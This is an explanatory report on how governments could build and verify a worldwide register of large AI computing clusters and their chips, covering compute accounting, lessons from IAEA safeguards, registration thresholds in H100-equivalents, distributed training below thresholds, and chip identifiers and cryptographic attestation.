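# How to build and maintain an accurate worldwide register of large AI computing clusters and their chips

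## Why compliance checks need a register of clusters and chips

A register of AI computing clusters is a maintained list of the large installations where companies and states train and run AI, with a record of the chips in each one. It supports other rules, such as limits on how large an AI system a company may train. Governments that set such a limit, or promise each other to stay under one, need a way to find out whether anyone has exceeded it. Most methods researchers have proposed for this begin with knowing how much computing capacity exists and who holds it.

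### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. An early essay on chip registration in the magazine Asterisk put the price of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the usual training chips, at $10,000 to $40,000 each. A physical cluster is a group of AI chips at one site, joined by a fast network. It is housed in a data centre, which is a building or part of a building and may hold several clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide and think that only a small fraction contain AI chips.

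Software can also make chips at different sites work as one machine. Such a group is a digital cluster, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly narrower definition, counting scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them.

A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, used to make it. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk and cite the EU's AI Act as a law that takes it into account. A cap on training compute forbids any run above a set number of FLOP.

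Testing finished models is a poor way to enforce such a cap. Baker and colleagues note that tests of public products miss every model that a developer keeps private, and that a dishonest developer may recognise a test and rig the answers. Tests also measure how a model behaves, whereas a cap concerns how it was made. Other ingredients would be hard for inspectors to track, because electricity has many other uses, and code and data take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

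Chips are better suited to compliance checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, argues that the most advanced models need huge amounts of computing power, that the installations are large enough to detect, and that governments can count hardware and withhold it. It adds that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Chip counts also help inspectors check a cap on compute. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, so multiplying that rate by the number of chips and the time available gives an upper limit on the compute their owner can have used for training. Without the number of chips, inspectors cannot calculate this limit or use it to check a developer's claim that it stayed below the cap.

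### From a list of clusters to a finding of compliance

Inspectors can use a register to check compliance in four steps. First, they list every large cluster. Second, they list the chips in each, which gives the total chip-hours available (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Third, they match those chip-hours against work that the operators can show is permitted. Fourth, they check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. If not, they can claim that no violation was possible with the unverified chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

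A hypothetical state is subject to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, roughly 40% of an H100's peak rate, a run at the cap needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours. The state declares clusters A, B and C, and its operators account for 95% of the chip-hours in each over 90 days. It has not declared a fourth cluster, D.

| Cluster | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Shown to be permitted work | Unexplained |
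|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 129.6 million | 123.1 million | 6.5 million |
| B | 30,000 | 64.8 million | 61.6 million | 3.2 million |
| C | 10,000 | 21.6 million | 20.5 million | 1.1 million |
| All registered | 100,000 | 216.0 million | 205.2 million | 10.8 million |
| D (undeclared) | 40,000 | 86.4 million | none | 86.4 million |

The finding looks safe if only the registered clusters are considered, because the unexplained 10.8 million chip-hours are about 16% of what a run at the cap requires. At the same rate, the gaps in A, B and C would add up to enough for a forbidden run after about 19 months. But cluster D, which is unregistered, could complete such a run in 72 days. Every register entry for A, B and C would still be true, and every log from them would still pass the checks, because those records don't cover activity in D.

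Omitting a smaller cluster can also let the state exceed the cap if the declared clusters have unexplained chip-hours. If D held 30,000 chips, its 64.8 million chip-hours would fall just short of the cap, but the 10.8 million unexplained hours from the declared clusters would bring the total to 75.6 million, which is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer to prevent this, for instance setting the limit for each separate check at half the overall limit. In the example, inspectors would then have to rule out any hidden cluster of more than about 16,000 chips, rather than 32,000.

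In the third step, technically the hardest, an operator has to show what its chips did without revealing its models. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, and one of their methods, re-running part of the declared work, needs a computing facility that both sides trust. A register does not solve this problem, but it supplies the total from which the permitted work is subtracted. Any error in that total causes an equal error in the remainder.

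Baker and colleagues divide compliance checking into four claims that an inspector must confirm: the declared work took place as described, that work obeyed the rules, the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and no undeclared clusters exist. A cheater will pick the claim where detection is least likely, so the regime is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false account of a declared cluster 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, a cheater would hide a cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught.

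The arithmetic above used only the number of chips per cluster, and Baker and colleagues accept that a registry of individual chips is not strictly necessary, though it makes verification easier. With only totals to check, however, an operator could move 5,000 chips between two sites and show them to inspectors at each in different weeks. Only a record of the individual chips would expose this. Scher and Thiergart go further and would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards, because separate data centres may come to operate as one and a secret data centre may be hard to spot.

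### Correctness and completeness

The example shows two ways a register can fail. Its entry for cluster A might give 60,000 chips when the cluster holds 50,000, or it might have no entry for cluster D. Nuclear inspectors have long called the two tests correctness and completeness. A register is correct if its entries are true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, the IAEA (2013) claims the right and the obligation to verify that what states declare is correct and complete. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, part of which the government had concealed within its declared nuclear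 programme. The IAEA has since concluded from Iraq and North Korea that its checks on declared material had worked well, but that it was poorly equipped to find undeclared material. Its governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that the IAEA should verify both correctness and completeness under the agreements, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021). In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including environmental sampling away from declared sites.

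It is harder to check that a declaration is complete than that its entries are accurate. A declaration lists how many chips are at each address and who owns them, so an inspector can visit a sample of the listed sites. The claim that no other cluster exists covers every other location, and there is no list of those to sample from. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to produce a great deal of evidence of various kinds, none of it conclusive by itself.

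The IAEA's yearly results show this difference. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. Sada El-Balad's Arabic-language news report *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* gives the 2025 figures as 75 and 63 out of 138. The narrower conclusion does not imply suspicion, since the IAEA was still evaluating those states. But after more than 25 years with the stronger protocol, the IAEA has still not confirmed that declarations are complete in almost half of the states that have accepted it.

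Two cases from the early 1990s are closer to the situation of a new AI register, which would have to start with millions of chips already in use. South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after dismantling its weapons programme, and North Korea both had to submit a first inventory. South Africa co-operated throughout, and the IAEA describes the process of checking that its inventory was complete as difficult and lengthy but in the end successful. North Korea co-operated at first but did so less and less as discrepancies came up, and the agency could not conclude whether its initial report was complete.

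AI chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Nuclear work leaves traces in dust that a laboratory can identify from a swipe, whereas Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips have no notable physical attributes and look, from a distance, like any other computer equipment. Chips should be easier to count, though. Nearly every state has some nuclear material on its territory, but Scher and Thiergart put the number of facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips at fewer than 20. If inspectors know how many chips have been made, they can subtract the registered ones to see how many are unexplained. The more chips the register accounts for, the smaller any hidden cluster can be. Harack and colleagues also rely on the number of chips being limited, but they caution that a state might make more in secret. They think secret production would be limited too, because money and skilled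 people that go into known factories are not available for hidden ones.

### Where the proposal came from and who would use it

The essay in Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, traces the idea to OpenAI researchers who observed in 2020 that chips are physical objects that people can count and inspect. It credits Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, with a framework for controls at the level of the chip, the data centre and the supply chain. Shavit also suggested that chips save occasional snapshots of their work during a training run, which a regulator could later compare with the developer's declaration. Scher and Thiergart list his 2023 paper, and one by Fist and Grunewald from the same year, among the earlier work on a registry of the owners and locations of AI chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the wider argument that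 governments can use computing hardware to see what is happening in AI, allocate resources and enforce rules.

The Asterisk essay describes a simple register that lists the unique number manufacturers already put on each chip alongside the owner's name, and is updated when the chip changes hands, breaks or is retired. The essay compares this to registering cars and shares, and does not present it as a difficult technical problem. That is plausible for chips that have not yet left the factory, but much less so for chips sold years ago, which is why Scher and Thiergart expect starting the register to be quite difficult.

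Public evidence suggests that no state or organisation keeps a complete worldwide register, but that evidence is thin and somewhat old. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that they knew of no central tracking, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. The UN brief of June 2025 still describes international reporting on large training runs as a proposal under discussion. A government may hold a better list than it has disclosed.

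A register would help enforce three kinds of rules: export controls, domestic regulation and international agreements. Export controls depend on where a chip ends up and who holds it, which a seller's invoice does not prove. In 2025, when the United States controlled exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, Baker and colleagues argued that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace sweeping bans on whole countries. In the domestic scheme that the UN brief describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check for that notice before granting access. An authority running such a scheme would need to know which companies can supply that much computing power. An international agreement places the greatest demands on a register, because the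 party with something to hide may be a state, with a state's money and ability to keep secrets.

### Whether secure chips would make a register unnecessary

Some researchers think the need to locate chips may be temporary. A chip's location would matter less if the chip itself could block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart mention one version, in which each chip needs an operating licence from an international regulator, and say that strong mechanisms of this kind could remove the need to locate chips. The technical basis is secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. Baker and colleagues explain that this software can constrain what the chip does and, using a secret key stored inside the chip, sign messages about its activity.

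The attraction is partly political, because armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all of them are. Harack and colleagues describe specialised hardware that might solve this problem by monitoring chips only on site and making it impossible to locate them accurately.

Experts disagree widely on whether rival states can rely this heavily on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The main worry is that a state could extract a chip's secret key or tamper with the chip in some other way. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors don't need to visit tamper-proof chips, but if chips only show signs of tampering afterwards, inspectors must check them at random. To do that, they need to know where the chips are.

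Existing chips are the other obstacle. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that new chips with better security would take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up most of the stock. It would be quicker to enclose existing chips in tamper-proof housings with a separate security processor, but someone has to find those chips first. A regime that relies on locked chips also has to show that no large group of unlocked ones exists, which is the same problem as showing that a register is complete. Secure hardware could eventually remove the need to record the exact location of each new chip, but the register would still need a count of the chips that lack the lock.

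## Deciding which clusters must be registered

Judging whether a register is complete requires a rule that defines a cluster and sets the size at which an operator must report one. If the definition or the size threshold is poorly chosen, a developer could carry out forbidden training without making a false declaration.

### Buildings, networks and digital clusters

The building is the simplest unit to register. Scher and Thiergart discuss a rule that would require a country to report every data centre above 5 MW. Such a site has an address and a large power connection, so inspectors can list it without knowing what computers are inside. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so the 5 MW threshold corresponds to roughly 4,200 chips.

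Electricity use is a poor indicator of AI computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that work other than AI uses more than 80% of data-centre power, so most of the buildings on the list would hold no AI chips. A fixed power threshold would also correspond to more computing capacity over time. AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that pace, a building at the 5 MW threshold could hold four times as much computing capacity after three years without using more power.

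A second option is to register groups of connected chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants the United States and China to lead a halt to the most advanced AI development. The treaty would cover any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s if the chips are in the same place, the connections between separate servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are networked to work together. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 Gbit/s, so ordinary users would not cross that threshold by accident.

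Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building meet this definition even if no cable connects them. Two such servers don't meet it, because they hold exactly 16 chips. Read literally, the definition also covers ten tenants who each keep two H100s in the same rented hall, although none of them has anything close to a large cluster.

The words "networked to work together" cover digital clusters, whose parts would appear as unrelated entries in a list of buildings. Large developers already train this way. Scher and Thiergart report that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips according to outside estimates. The think tank IFP expects the largest future clusters to span multiple data centres too, possibly in different parts of the country.

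Suppose a company trains one model on 12,000 H100s, with 8,000 in a single hall and the other 4,000 spread across 250 offices, 16 to an office. A rule with a 5 MW threshold for each site would cover the hall, which draws nearly 10 MW, but none of the offices. A rule for sites with more than 16 chips would give the same result. Only a rule about digital clusters would cover all 12,000 chips.

A digital cluster exists only while its software is running. Two data centres may train one model together in March and serve separate customers in April, and an inspector who counts the chips in one hall cannot see which other halls belong to the same digital cluster. In a cloud data centre, tenants can form and dissolve these clusters without moving any hardware. It is therefore more practical to register each physical cluster and record its links to others. Inspectors can check each entry on site and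 add up linked entries when they need the size of a digital cluster.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips differ in speed, so a threshold based on the number of chips would count a slow old chip the same as a fast new one. The MIRI draft sets one H100-equivalent at 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations per second) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. An operator calculates a cluster's size in H100-equivalents by adding up the speeds of its chips in TFLOP/s and dividing by 990. The chip speeds in the table come from another MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

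| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 51 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2,250 | 2.27 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600 | 0.61 | 27 |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 0.20 | 81 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 0.93 | 18 |

These values depend on numerical precision. An H100 can calculate with less exact 8-bit numbers (FP8) at 1,980 TFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. The older A100 has no FP8 mode. It is worth 0.32 of an H100 if both use 16 bits, but only 0.16 if the H100 uses 8. A hall of 10,000 A100s counts as about 3,150 H100-equivalents under the 16-bit convention and 1,580 under the 8-bit one. If two countries chose different conventions, their totals for identical halls would differ by a factor of two, and each might suspect the other of a false declaration.

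The draft offers a second measure that removes most of this problem. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is two times the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it performs 990 trillion, and 2 × 990 × 8 is also 15,840, because the chip's speed doubles when the length of the numbers halves. This isn't true of every chip, so a register would still need an official table with one TPP value per chip model.

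Such a table would also prevent operators from reporting the wrong chip speed. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that chips reach only when many of the numbers are zero and can be skipped. For the H100, this figure is about twice the ordinary one. The draft excludes it, but an operator who copied it from a brochure would report a cluster at about double its true size.

The draft counts training runs under a separate rule, which takes the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ FP8 operations therefore counts in full, and a developer cannot halve its total by using a shorter number format. But chips perform FP8 operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a cluster of a given size reaches a cap sooner when it trains in FP8.

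### From a training cap to a cluster threshold

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Which clusters matter under these limits depends on how long they take to reach them, which is the limit divided by the number of operations a cluster performs per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses only a share of their top speed, called utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They need about 631,000 seconds (7.3 days) to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

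| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2.0 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |

All the times in the table would double in FP16. The example of clusters A to D in the previous section used a slower rate, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. At the FP8 rate in the table, the undeclared cluster D would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days instead of 72.

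A threshold of 16 chips suits a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but would make little sense for a cap of 10²⁶, which 16 chips would take 200 years to reach. To choose a threshold, regulators need to know the longest training run a cheater would tolerate. Rahman estimates this with a formula from the research group Epoch AI. A run that goes on too long loses out to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The maximum sensible length, in years, is one divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for those three things. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37 times a year for chip performance per dollar, 3 times for training methods and 3.5 times for spending. The sum is 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.66, which gives about four and a half months. Under the MIRI draft, which would slow all three, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, and the limit rises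 to 740 days.

These run lengths determine the registration thresholds. At today's pace of AI progress, a single cluster needs about 8,500 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within the longest worthwhile run. If progress slowed as much as Rahman assumes, it would need about 1,600. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figures are 85 and 16. So the more an agreement slows AI progress, the smaller the clusters it has to register, because longer runs remain worthwhile for a cheater.

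Any such threshold would soon be too high. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. If the aim is to prevent dangerous abilities, both the cap and the cluster threshold have to come down over time. The MIRI draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. The draft already mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next threshold.

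### Thresholds in proposals and law

Published thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because they serve different purposes.

| Source | Clusters covered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, preparation before the treaty | More than 1,000 H100-equivalents | Tracking by each state at home |
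| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips used for several months | Scope of a study |
| US order of 2023, now revoked | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Reports to the US government |

The MIRI draft gives two practical reasons for choosing 16, besides the two years such a cluster needs to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would have to register, and still smaller clusters would be even harder to find. The draft describes many of its numbers as best guesses and says that many would need further study.

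Baker and colleagues, in their working paper for the research institute RAND, consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. At the FP8 rate above, 2,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, and 5,000 perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ in six months. Their scope therefore fits a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would miss most violations of a cap of 10²⁴. The speaker in an older interview, *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, suggests a similar size. They want a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, which could begin as a voluntary scheme.

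The US order was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. According to Rahman, the order and the proposed rule to implement it covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with connections faster than 300 Gbit/s. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. At either speed, the 40,000 chips of cluster D would have been exempt, although they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. This gap mattered less for the order's own purpose, which was to inform the government about American companies, not to reassure a rival state. The order also required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP directly.

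### Training on clusters below the threshold

Distributed training weakens the assumption behind all these thresholds, which is that a training run takes place in one cluster. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after almost every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods compress the data exchanged and let each group of chips train separately for many steps before the groups combine their results, so groups in different places can train one model over much slower connections.

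Rahman simulated whether a well-funded developer could use these methods to escape registration by keeping every site below the 16-chip threshold, and concluded that it could, for runs above the caps in the MIRI draft, the EU's AI Act and Californian law. Splitting the work costs money and wastes computing power, and the losses grow steeply with the number of sites. In the central comparison, the distributed run costs about three times as much as the same run at one site. A company in a free market would have no reason to pay this, but a state trying to break a treaty might.

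The evidence is stronger for small runs than for large ones. The largest real run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI cap. The simulation's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest scenarios extend them to up to 250 times as many. Rahman regards the general finding as robust but the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP as very uncertain. Some of the simulation's assumptions favor the cheater, such as an ample supply of good training data, but these training methods are still improving.

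Under the MIRI definition, splitting a run in this way is already illegal. Sites that train one model together are "networked to work together", so they form one large cluster that someone should have registered. But inspectors who found one site would see a small group of chips that looks exempt, and would have to prove its connection to the others, a problem that a better definition cannot solve.

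The paper also rates countermeasures to distributed training. It describes limits on internet speed as too harmful to everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic as too easy to evade. It recommends short-notice inspections, and also whistleblower programmes, because an operation with many sites needs many people. It gives its best overall rating to a chip registry combined with location verification, which it rates as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. Distributed training uses computing power less efficiently than one big cluster, so it needs more chips in total, and a registry that already tracks most chips leaves fewer available for it. But existing chips lack the location feature, and a developer could mix old untracked chips with new ones.

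Rahman also proposes a threshold that covers memory as well as speed. A group of chips with plenty of memory can hold a larger model, which reduces the losses from splitting the work. A cluster would have to register if either its speed or its memory exceeded that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half. It would also require more owners to register. Owners of the 80 GB A100, for example, would have to register at 17 chips, whereas a limit on speed alone would exempt them up to 50.

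### Chips or data centres

Distributed training is also the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centres. If a large run needs 100,000 H100s in one place, inspectors only have to look for sites of that size. If 20 sites with 5,000 each can do the same work, all sites of that smaller size matter, and a state could probably hide them. A state could easily afford to split the run even if this made it 30% more expensive (their illustrative figure). About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, which is enough to power such a site.

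Their second argument is that a register of data centres would include buildings that run a government's secret networks, where states will resist inspections. Inspectors who did get in would mostly be checking for AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart think it may be easier to track the chips from the start. They add that this is feasible for new chips because few factories make them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a scheme based almost entirely on tracking chips, with no minimum cluster size. States would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would keep data-centre-quality chips only in known types of facility, except for limited periods in transit. Inspectors would have to show that "not many" chips were in use at undeclared locations, so states would still need to agree on a limit for missing chips. Such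 a limit suits distributed training better than a minimum cluster size does, because 4,000 missing chips count the same whether they are in one hall or in 250 offices.

Anyone tracking chips must decide which ones count, and there is no sharp line between AI chips and others. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in US export controls, which regulators have already had to revise once, and they warn that people might one day pool gaming cards for AI training. The MIRI draft avoids the question by setting a threshold for the capacity of the whole cluster. Any chips that could train or run AI count towards the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, whatever use they are marketed for. A film studio with enough graphics cards might therefore have to register.

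Data centres are a better unit to register than chips when the other side is not trying hard to cheat, as with most domestic regulation. A government that wants to know which companies could train a very large model can ask the owners of large sites, and few of them will risk prosecution by hiding one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that looking for sites may also work if only clusters of more than 50,000 chips matter, although they consider it less robust than tracking the chips. Satellite images, electricity records and inspections all relate to places, so even a register of chips has to record which building each chip is in.

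For a treaty between rivals, the three units are best used together. The register in the MIRI draft does this, as it would list each cluster with its location and the type, number and identifiers of its chips. For chips outside such clusters, the draft only requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and notice new clusters, on the assumption that few powerful chips will remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. Rahman's results make that assumption risky, since a developer who wanted to split a run would look for these remaining chips.

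### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold leaves fewer chips outside the register, but the number of registrants grows much faster than the number of registered chips. Scher and colleagues note that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. The following figures are invented but follow this general pattern. In them, 2% of entries are assumed to contain an error, such as a wrong chip count or a cluster that has since moved.

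| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Clusters to register | Capacity covered | Capacity in smaller clusters | Entries with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 10.0 million | 3.6 million | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.0 million | 1.6 million | 20 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 13.0 million | 0.6 million | 100 |
| 16 | 25,000 | 13.6 million | none above 16 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 adds 800 registrants and 2 million H100-equivalents. Lowering it from 100 to 16 adds 20,000 registrants but only 0.6 million H100-equivalents. Those last chips still matter, because less than 7% of them would equal cluster D if someone could pool them efficiently.

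The errors affect the inspectors' time more than the total. A wrong entry for a cluster of 30 chips hardly changes a total of 13.6 million, but an inspector cannot know in advance whether a discrepancy is a clerical mistake or a sign of diversion, and so must investigate each one. If each takes two days to resolve, the register with the highest threshold requires 8 inspector-days and the one with the lowest requires 1,000. The true gap is probably wider, because a university department or a small company is likely to keep poorer records than a large cloud provider. A low threshold would also lead to more disputes about clusters close to it, where a single extra server or a small change in a chip's official speed decides whether the owner has to register.

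A low threshold can also cover more clusters than inspectors are able to find in time. The main text of the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to list all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. According to its appendix on finding chips, however, authorities would have all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents under monitoring by day 100, but those between 16 and 100 only after two years. A cluster of 90 H100s could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 130 days, long before authorities expected to find it.

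The paper mentions an alternative in which the duty to declare clusters starts with the largest and extends to smaller ones in stages. This would keep the legal threshold closer to what inspectors can check, but the paper warns that it would also give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

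## Identifying each chip

One H100 looks just like another, so an inspector who finds one needs an identifier to match it to its register entry. AI chips already carry several identifiers, and some are much easier to copy than others.

### What a good identifier needs

A good identifier is unique to one chip and stays with it through resale, software updates and repair. Inspectors need to be able to read it while the chip is working, since operators would resist an inventory that required shutting down a cluster. It should also be hard to forge, and it should be tied to the silicon that does the calculations, because a workshop can replace the circuit board around it.

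No identifier in use today clearly has all five properties. The table lists identifiers from the weakest to the strongest in principle, though the last one is also the least proven.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | How inspectors read it | After a repair | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Board maker | By eye or barcode scanner | Lost if the labelled part changes | Yes, by printing a label |
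| Stored board or module serial | Board maker | Through the server's software | Changes with the board | Yes |
| Device number readable by software | Chip maker | Through the chip's driver | Depends on where it is stored | Yes, by faking the reply |
| Number fixed in the silicon | Chip maker | Through the chip's driver | Stays with the silicon | Yes, since it is not secret |
| Secret key | Chip maker | Chip signs a random number | Stays with the silicon, though checks may fail | Only by extracting the key |
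| Hardware fingerprint | Nobody, it arises in manufacture | Timed test on the chip | Unknown | Unknown |

### Serial numbers and device numbers

Each Nvidia GPU card has a sticker with a serial number and barcode, according to *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023). Reading the sticker usually means opening the server, but the number is also available through nvidia-smi, Nvidia's program for reporting the state of its GPUs. Nvidia's manual for the program describes the serial number as globally unique, unchangeable and identical to the one on the board.

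Many servers can also report a GPU's serial number through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. An inspector can query the controller while the GPUs are busy. But Nvidia warns that some servers have no controller, and that some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

The guide's sample output shows the same serial number for a baseboard, which carries several GPUs, and for a single GPU. The number is probably a placeholder, but a database that stored only serial numbers would merge the two parts into one. Each entry therefore has to include the type of part along with its serial number.

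Gaming cards may have no usable serial number. A user in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through nvidia-smi output posted online and found no serial numbers for GeForce cards, which several companies make. A forum post is weak evidence, but missing serial numbers would matter for the MIRI draft because its threshold counts gaming cards.

For such cards a register could use the UUID, a number that Nvidia assigns to the GPU itself. It is not printed on any label, so an inspector cannot match a card to its register entry by eye. Newer software also reports a Per Device Identifier, which Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines as a 64-bit value, long enough to give every GPU a different number. Nvidia guarantees that both numbers are unique, but its definitions do not specify whether they are stored in the silicon or elsewhere on the board.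 The location matters because skilled workshops can move a GPU from one board to another.

A manufacturer can write an identifying number into a chip's die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, using microscopic fuses that can be set only once. The number then stays with the die if it is moved to a new board. But the number isn't secret, and the owner controls the computer that passes it on. Anyone who has read the number can make another device report it.

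The register can detect some copied chip numbers by checking for duplicates. If two sites report the same number on the same day, at least one report is false. This check works only if both sites report. For example, an operator could move 2,000 H100s from a declared site to a hidden one and leave cheaper cards in their place that report the H100s' numbers. The hidden site reports nothing, so each number appears once, at the expected address, and the register shows no error.

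### Duplicate numbers in phone registers

Phone registers have the same weakness. Every mobile phone has an IMEI, a 15-digit number that it sends when it connects to a network. The GSMA, an industry association, assigns blocks of numbers to manufacturers, which store one in each phone. Many countries use the numbers to block stolen phones.

In 2020 police in Meerut, India, reported that more than 13,500 phones of one brand were using a single IMEI, which they discovered after an officer took his phone in for repair. A network that blocked this number to disable one stolen phone would have cut off more than 13,500 owners. The case shows that a central authority can allot every number correctly and still have no control over what manufacturers and repair shops write into the devices. It covers only one number in one country, so it does not show how common duplicates are worldwide.

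Duplicate identifiers are easier to prevent in a chip register than in a phone register, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips and can check for duplicates before shipping them. But most owners need their phones to connect to a network, where a duplicate can be detected, while an AI chip can work for years in a building with no connection to the register.

### Secret keys and attestation

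A chip can use a pair of keys to prove its identity without revealing anything that others could copy. The private key stays inside the chip, and the register stores the public key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key. The inspector uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. A cheater can't reuse a recorded signature, because each check uses a different number.

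The inspector also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer vouches for this with a certificate, a signed statement about the key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how this works in Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside a chip. The block receives a secret seed from the chip's fuses and produces a certificate request, which an outside authority signs using a protected device on an isolated factory network. A register could collect the public key at this point, before the chip leaves the factory.

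Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that the company fuses a private signing key into its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a fused key in the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia introduced the security features that rely on this key with Hopper, so a register cannot count on checking older chips such as the A100 in the same way.

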